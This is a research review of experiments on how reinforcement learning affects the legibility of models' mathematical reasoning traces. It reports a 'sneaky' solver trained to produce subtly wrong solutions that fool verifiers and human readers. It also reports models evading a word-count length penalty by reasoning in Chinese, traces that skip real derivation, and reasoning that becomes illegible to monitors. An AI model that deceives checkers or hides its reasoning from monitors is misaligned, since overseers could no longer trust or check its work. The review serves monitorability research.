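### School mathematics under a time limit

The researchers started with a model already trained on a variety of mathematical text, including human-written solutions. They then trained it with PPO on grade-school problems, rewarding right answers and applying a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. As accuracy rose, the solutions grew longer because the model began to solve each problem in several ways. Later the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. At about 8,000 steps, accuracy dropped because the solutions had reached the maximum length.

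A final-answer reward could well encourage the extra length, since solving the problem a second way can reveal a mistake in the first attempt, but that doesn't explain why the text stopped making sense.

In the main experiment, 75 people had at most 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, and they made 15,983 judgments in total. About half of the solutions were correct, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The readers could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones, but they were slower and less accurate with solutions from the trained model after 3,000 and 7,000 steps. The paper plots their accuracy but doesn't give the values. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a shorter summary, reports nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions. The decline was largest on problems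 that the model could not solve reliably.

This test measures more than legibility in the sense used so far, because a reader who runs out of time on a long but clear solution counts the same as one who can't follow the text. The problems may also have become harder, because the researchers excluded those on which a model's sampled solutions were all right or all wrong, and an accurate model gets most of the easy ones right every time. But this probably isn't the main reason for the decline, since readers did better with another set of models that had also become more accurate.

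### A solver and a weaker verifier

Those other models came from a game that Kirchner and colleagues designed to keep solutions checkable, played between a solver and a much smaller verifier. The verifier's pre-training used about a thousandth as much computation as the solver's. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct, and the solver then trains in two roles. In the helpful role it is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly. The sneaky solutions are added to the verifier's next round of training, so it is less likely to accept similar errors again.

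The reward that worked best puts convincingness ahead of correctness. Suppose the verifier scores four helpful solutions 2, 1, 0 and −1 for convincingness. The average is 0.5, so the first two are above it by 1.5 and 0.5. If the first is correct, it earns +1.5, and if the second is wrong, it earns −0.5. The other two earn −1 each, even if their answers are correct. A correct solution that scores below the average can therefore earn less than a wrong one that scores slightly above it.

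Over successive rounds, the helpful solver became more accurate, and readers judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the starting model's. But it was less accurate than a model trained on answers alone, a gap the researchers call a legibility tax. OpenAI reports that the helpful solver gained half as much accuracy as the model trained on answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives their accuracies as 60% for the helpful solver and 80% for the other model, which would mean that the starting model scored about 40%.

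The only human input during training was the known answers to the problems. So final-answer labels can improve the written steps if they are first used to train a second model, here the verifier, that responds to the text, as in Uesato and colleagues' experiment. But with a verifier ten times smaller, training became unstable, and the solver filled its solutions with phrases about introducing useful concepts. With a verifier as large as the solver, accuracy was high but the text was again hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a solver can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier like itself. A strong verifier may also not need clear text. The researchers didn't tune the settings separately for each verifier size, so size may not have caused either failure.

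The evidence on the sneaky role is weaker because it comes from a pilot study with ten readers, who saw the rounds in order over a month and may have learned or tired along the way. They became worse at spotting errors in sneaky solutions from later rounds, which had more subtle flaws. One such solution calculates 3 × 5 = 15 for a problem in which Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3. The same pilot found no significant improvement in readers' accuracy when the solver had no roles and earned reward only for convincing the verifier.

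### Rewriting the solution afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could reason in any form and a second model could make the result readable. Kim and Lee tried this on school problems. They trained a solver with seven billion parameters on final answers alone, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions. The translator played the game with the verifier, but in its helpful role it had to keep the solver's answer, even if it was wrong.

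| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained on final answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single model trained with a version of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator avoids almost all of the tax, but the comparison with the original game may be too favorable to the translator. The game kept only about a quarter of the accuracy gain in Kim and Lee's version, compared with half in OpenAI's. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their single model had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may also have lowered its score. They did not test the translations on people, though they observed that the text became shorter and more structured.

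Training links the translation to the solver's reasoning trace only through the final answer, so the translator could write a clean derivation for an answer that the solver reached by a shortcut. Such a derivation is fine for checking the answer but less useful for finding out how the solver reached it.

### Final-answer training compared with imitation

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, tested whether a final-answer reward makes a model's text less legible than supervised fine-tuning does. They trained three small base models on GSM8K, either by rewarding correct final answers or by fine-tuning on the dataset's written solutions, and repeated each kind of training five times.

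To measure legibility, they showed three other small models successively longer parts of each trace, without the question, and had them guess the trained model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. This measure is close to what earlier sections called sufficiency. In the table, a negative difference means that traces from final-answer training were harder to use than those from imitation.

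| Model | Accuracy before | After final-answer reward | After imitation | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The untrained models kept writing new questions after answering the first one, so the "before" column counts a problem as solved if either the first or the last answer was right. Much of Qwen's improvement came from learning to stop after its answer, while Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve the problems. Sullivan and Koller conclude that odd language appears when a model has to discover new behavior instead of using abilities it already has.

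This is plausible, but a comparison of three models isn't enough to establish it, because they also differ in training data and size. The experiment also has no legibility scores for the untrained models, so the gap could exist because imitating human solutions made the text clearer, even if the final-answer reward had no effect on legibility. The gap remained when the researchers compared versions of Llama and Gemma with similar accuracy, so it isn't a side effect of imitation's higher accuracy.

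For Llama and Gemma, models trained on final answers also had more trouble reading one another's reasoning than models trained by imitation did. Each training run seems to have produced distinct writing habits, which would make it harder to use one trained model to monitor another.

The paper also contains a theorem that limiting language drift always limits the reward a model can earn. It defines drift as the divergence between the model's distribution over traces and answers and that of human writers. The trouble is that a model can drift in this sense without writing anything odd. Suppose that people give the right answer 90% of the time after any given trace, and that a model writes exactly the same traces but gives the right answer 99% of the time. Its drift is

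0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.01) ≈ 0.14

The drift is about 0.60 at 99.99% accuracy and grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%, even though the traces remain just as readable.

Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if people usually get a problem wrong, a model that kept their traces but answered correctly would have changed what those traces mean. But a model that answers correctly could also write a correct derivation in ordinary English that people rarely think of. This would be drift under the theorem, but a reader could follow it easily. So the theorem doesn't show that legibility has to reduce accuracy, and they have not yet tested it by experiment. Their other main result, that a final-answer reward sets no upper limit on drift, fits the earlier argument that such a reward does not depend on wording.

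### Temperature, departure and length

In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (January 2026), Julian H, RohanS and colleagues varied several training settings besides the reward to see which would produce illegible reasoning. They used GRPO on two models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The problems came from GSM8K and Big-Math, a larger collection that includes harder mathematics.

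| Setting | Accuracy | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.5 with a bonus for unpredictability, GSM8K | stable or rising | more and more nonsense tokens |
| The same without the bonus, or at temperature 1.3 | no figure given | little or no nonsense |
| Temperature 1.5 without the bonus, about 64,000 Big-Math problems | correct answers despite nonsense | some nonsense, even when sampled at temperature 1 |
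| Reward for departing from the starting model | often high | normal solution, then a long tail of junk |
| The same at temperature 0.3 | correct answers | often fully legible |
| Fixed budget of 50 tokens | fell | readable, but little real calculation |
| Budget gradually reduced | from a peak of 80% to 47% | generally legible |

A judge model, Grok 4 Fast, scored readability from 0 to 100. Its instructions covered grammar, word choice and ease of understanding, but also whether the text was in English and neither too long nor too short, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the text was nonsense. In the high-temperature runs it almost certainly does, because the printed samples contain fragments of computer code and stray words in several scripts.

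**Temperature** acts on the text directly. At temperature T, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. In an invented example, one sensible token has a probability of 99%, and 10,000 senseless ones share the remaining 1% equally. The sensible token's probability falls to about 80% at temperature 1.3 and about 50% at 1.5, so a modest increase in temperature can fill a trace with senseless tokens.

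If a response contains nonsense but still reaches the right answer, GRPO gives the nonsense the same positive advantage as the calculation. The model then learns to write some nonsense unprompted, which would explain why it remained on Big-Math when the researchers sampled at temperature 1. The entropy bonus adds to the problem by rewarding the model for spreading its probability over more tokens.

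The nonsense appeared in final answers as well as traces, unlike in Jose's survey, where the answers were always clear. Independent runs often settled on the same odd tokens, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate". The starting model may already give these tokens some probability in many contexts.

Training usually penalizes a model for moving away from the starting model. The researchers also reversed the sign of this penalty, so that the model got more reward for moving away. The measure of departure is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the tokens that the trained model writes. If the starting model would write a token one time in a million and the trained model writes it every time, that token contributes ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. The easiest way to get this reward without losing the one for correctness is to solve the problem normally and then write the strange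 tokens, which is roughly what the models did. At a temperature of 0.3, models often stayed legible despite the same incentive, perhaps because they seldom sampled anything strange enough to reinforce.

### Short traces and skipped steps

For the length experiments, the researchers adapted a reward that Aggarwal and Welleck had introduced in 2025. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes it as a way to make a model keep to a length stated in its prompt. In essence, the reward is

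reward = 1 if correct, otherwise 0, minus s × |token budget − tokens used|

where s is a small constant. At first this worked fairly well. After 8,000 examples with budgets of either 10 or 500 tokens, the larger model used about 270 tokens on the 10-token problems and solved 86.5% of them, compared with 88.8% on the 500-token problems. With 500 tokens to fill, it sometimes invented a second problem to pad its response.

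After longer training with a budget of 50 tokens on every problem, the model learned to use exactly 50 tokens and mostly stopped calculating. In one problem, A finishes a 200-meter race in 18 seconds, 7 seconds ahead of B, and the task is to find how many meters A wins by. Every sentence of the model's trace is legible, but the trace contains no derivation. It consists of statements that both speeds and the difference in times are known, followed by an answer of 14 meters. The correct answer is 56 meters.

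GRPO's normalization probably contributed. When a group's answers are all right or all wrong, a small difference in reward can count as much as a mistake, as with DeepSeek's language reward. If four of five correct responses used exactly 50 tokens and the fifth used 60, the fifth would get the same advantage as if its answer had been wrong. This would also explain why Julian H and colleagues saw even the training reward fall over time.

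They then stopped penalizing small misses and reduced the budget gradually. The model ended up using about 180 tokens and tended to write only a plan in its trace, leaving the calculations for the answer. They never obtained the compressed, illegible but still working trace they were looking for. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) describes a similar limit, where accuracy collapses once too strong a penalty makes answers shorter than the model can manage.

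Other work on length pressure gives mixed results. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares three methods on three reasoning models and reports no consistent harm. It also describes two earlier experiments with length penalties. In the first, the penalty had no consistent effect on how well a monitor could use the traces. That penalty counted words, and some models evaded it by reasoning in Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words, so a simple counter would probably register very few. In the second, which used toy tasks, a length penalty made traces less useful to a monitor.

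Brevity may lead to skipped steps more often than to strange wording. Roytburg and colleagues found a link between longer traces and higher transfer utility, which fits this idea, but the models they compared differ in many ways besides trace length.

Forcing a model to write more may be worse for its wording. One commenter on *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* had trained a four-billion-parameter model to forecast events, and its reasoning traces got shorter because the task was too hard for reasoning to help. The commenter then penalized traces whose length fell outside a target range. The text was normal with a range of 200 to 1,000 tokens, strange with 800 to 1,200, and complete gibberish with a target around 1,600. This is only an anecdote, since the commenter had deleted the logs, but when extra text doesn't improve the answer, training on the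 answer puts little pressure on that text to make sense.

### The reward without the other pressures

In the January study, the best evidence about the reward itself comes from runs at ordinary temperatures with no added incentive. These runs usually produced few abnormal tokens, though there were exceptions. On Big-Math, the control model trained at temperature 1 wrote less readable traces than the high-temperature model when its answers were wrong. The researchers couldn't explain this, but they suggest that the high-temperature model may have learned to concentrate its probability on fewer tokens, which would make its text cleaner at temperature 1.

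Most of the nonsense in this study therefore came from the settings, and the final-answer reward allowed it to persist. This is consistent with Kirchner and colleagues' finding that a model's solutions became unintelligible under little more than a final-answer reward. They trained for 7,000 steps before the last test on readers, whereas this study's 64,000 problems, at the usual 128 per step, amount to only 500 steps. Their model was also much larger, and its illegible text consisted of repeated solutions run together rather than random tokens. Its solutions became largely unintelligible only later in the run, so a final-answer reward may need long training to damage the text by itself.

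### Whether the nonsense tokens helped

Julian H and colleagues think that their models learned to ignore the nonsense. In one trace, nonsense surrounds a calculation of how long Carrie must babysit at $80 a week to afford an $800 phone after a $240 trade-in, but the steps 800 − 240 = 560 and 560 / 80 = 7 are both legible. In another, a stray word replaces the label of a sum, but the sum, 4 + 6 = 10, is intact. When the researchers asked a model what its strange tokens meant, it restated the solution. This is weak evidence that the model ignores them, since a model might be unable to explain tokens that it does use.

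They did not remove the nonsense to test whether it helps the model. Like the commenter on Jose's study, they suggest training on cleaned traces, and they would compare that model with a copy of the starting model trained on the unedited ones. If the nonsense helps, the copy trained on unedited traces should be more accurate.

*Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* reports that a small model rewarded for correct answers and illegible reasoning never found reasoning that was both illegible and helpful.

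Larger models and longer training runs could give different results. One commenter on the January study expects that a model that keeps producing gibberish will eventually make some use of it, because using it occasionally would earn more reward than always ignoring it. The researchers also consider this possible. If the commenter is right, nonsense that starts as a harmless by-product of the training settings could later become part of the model's reasoning, even if training never rewards the model for hiding that reasoning.
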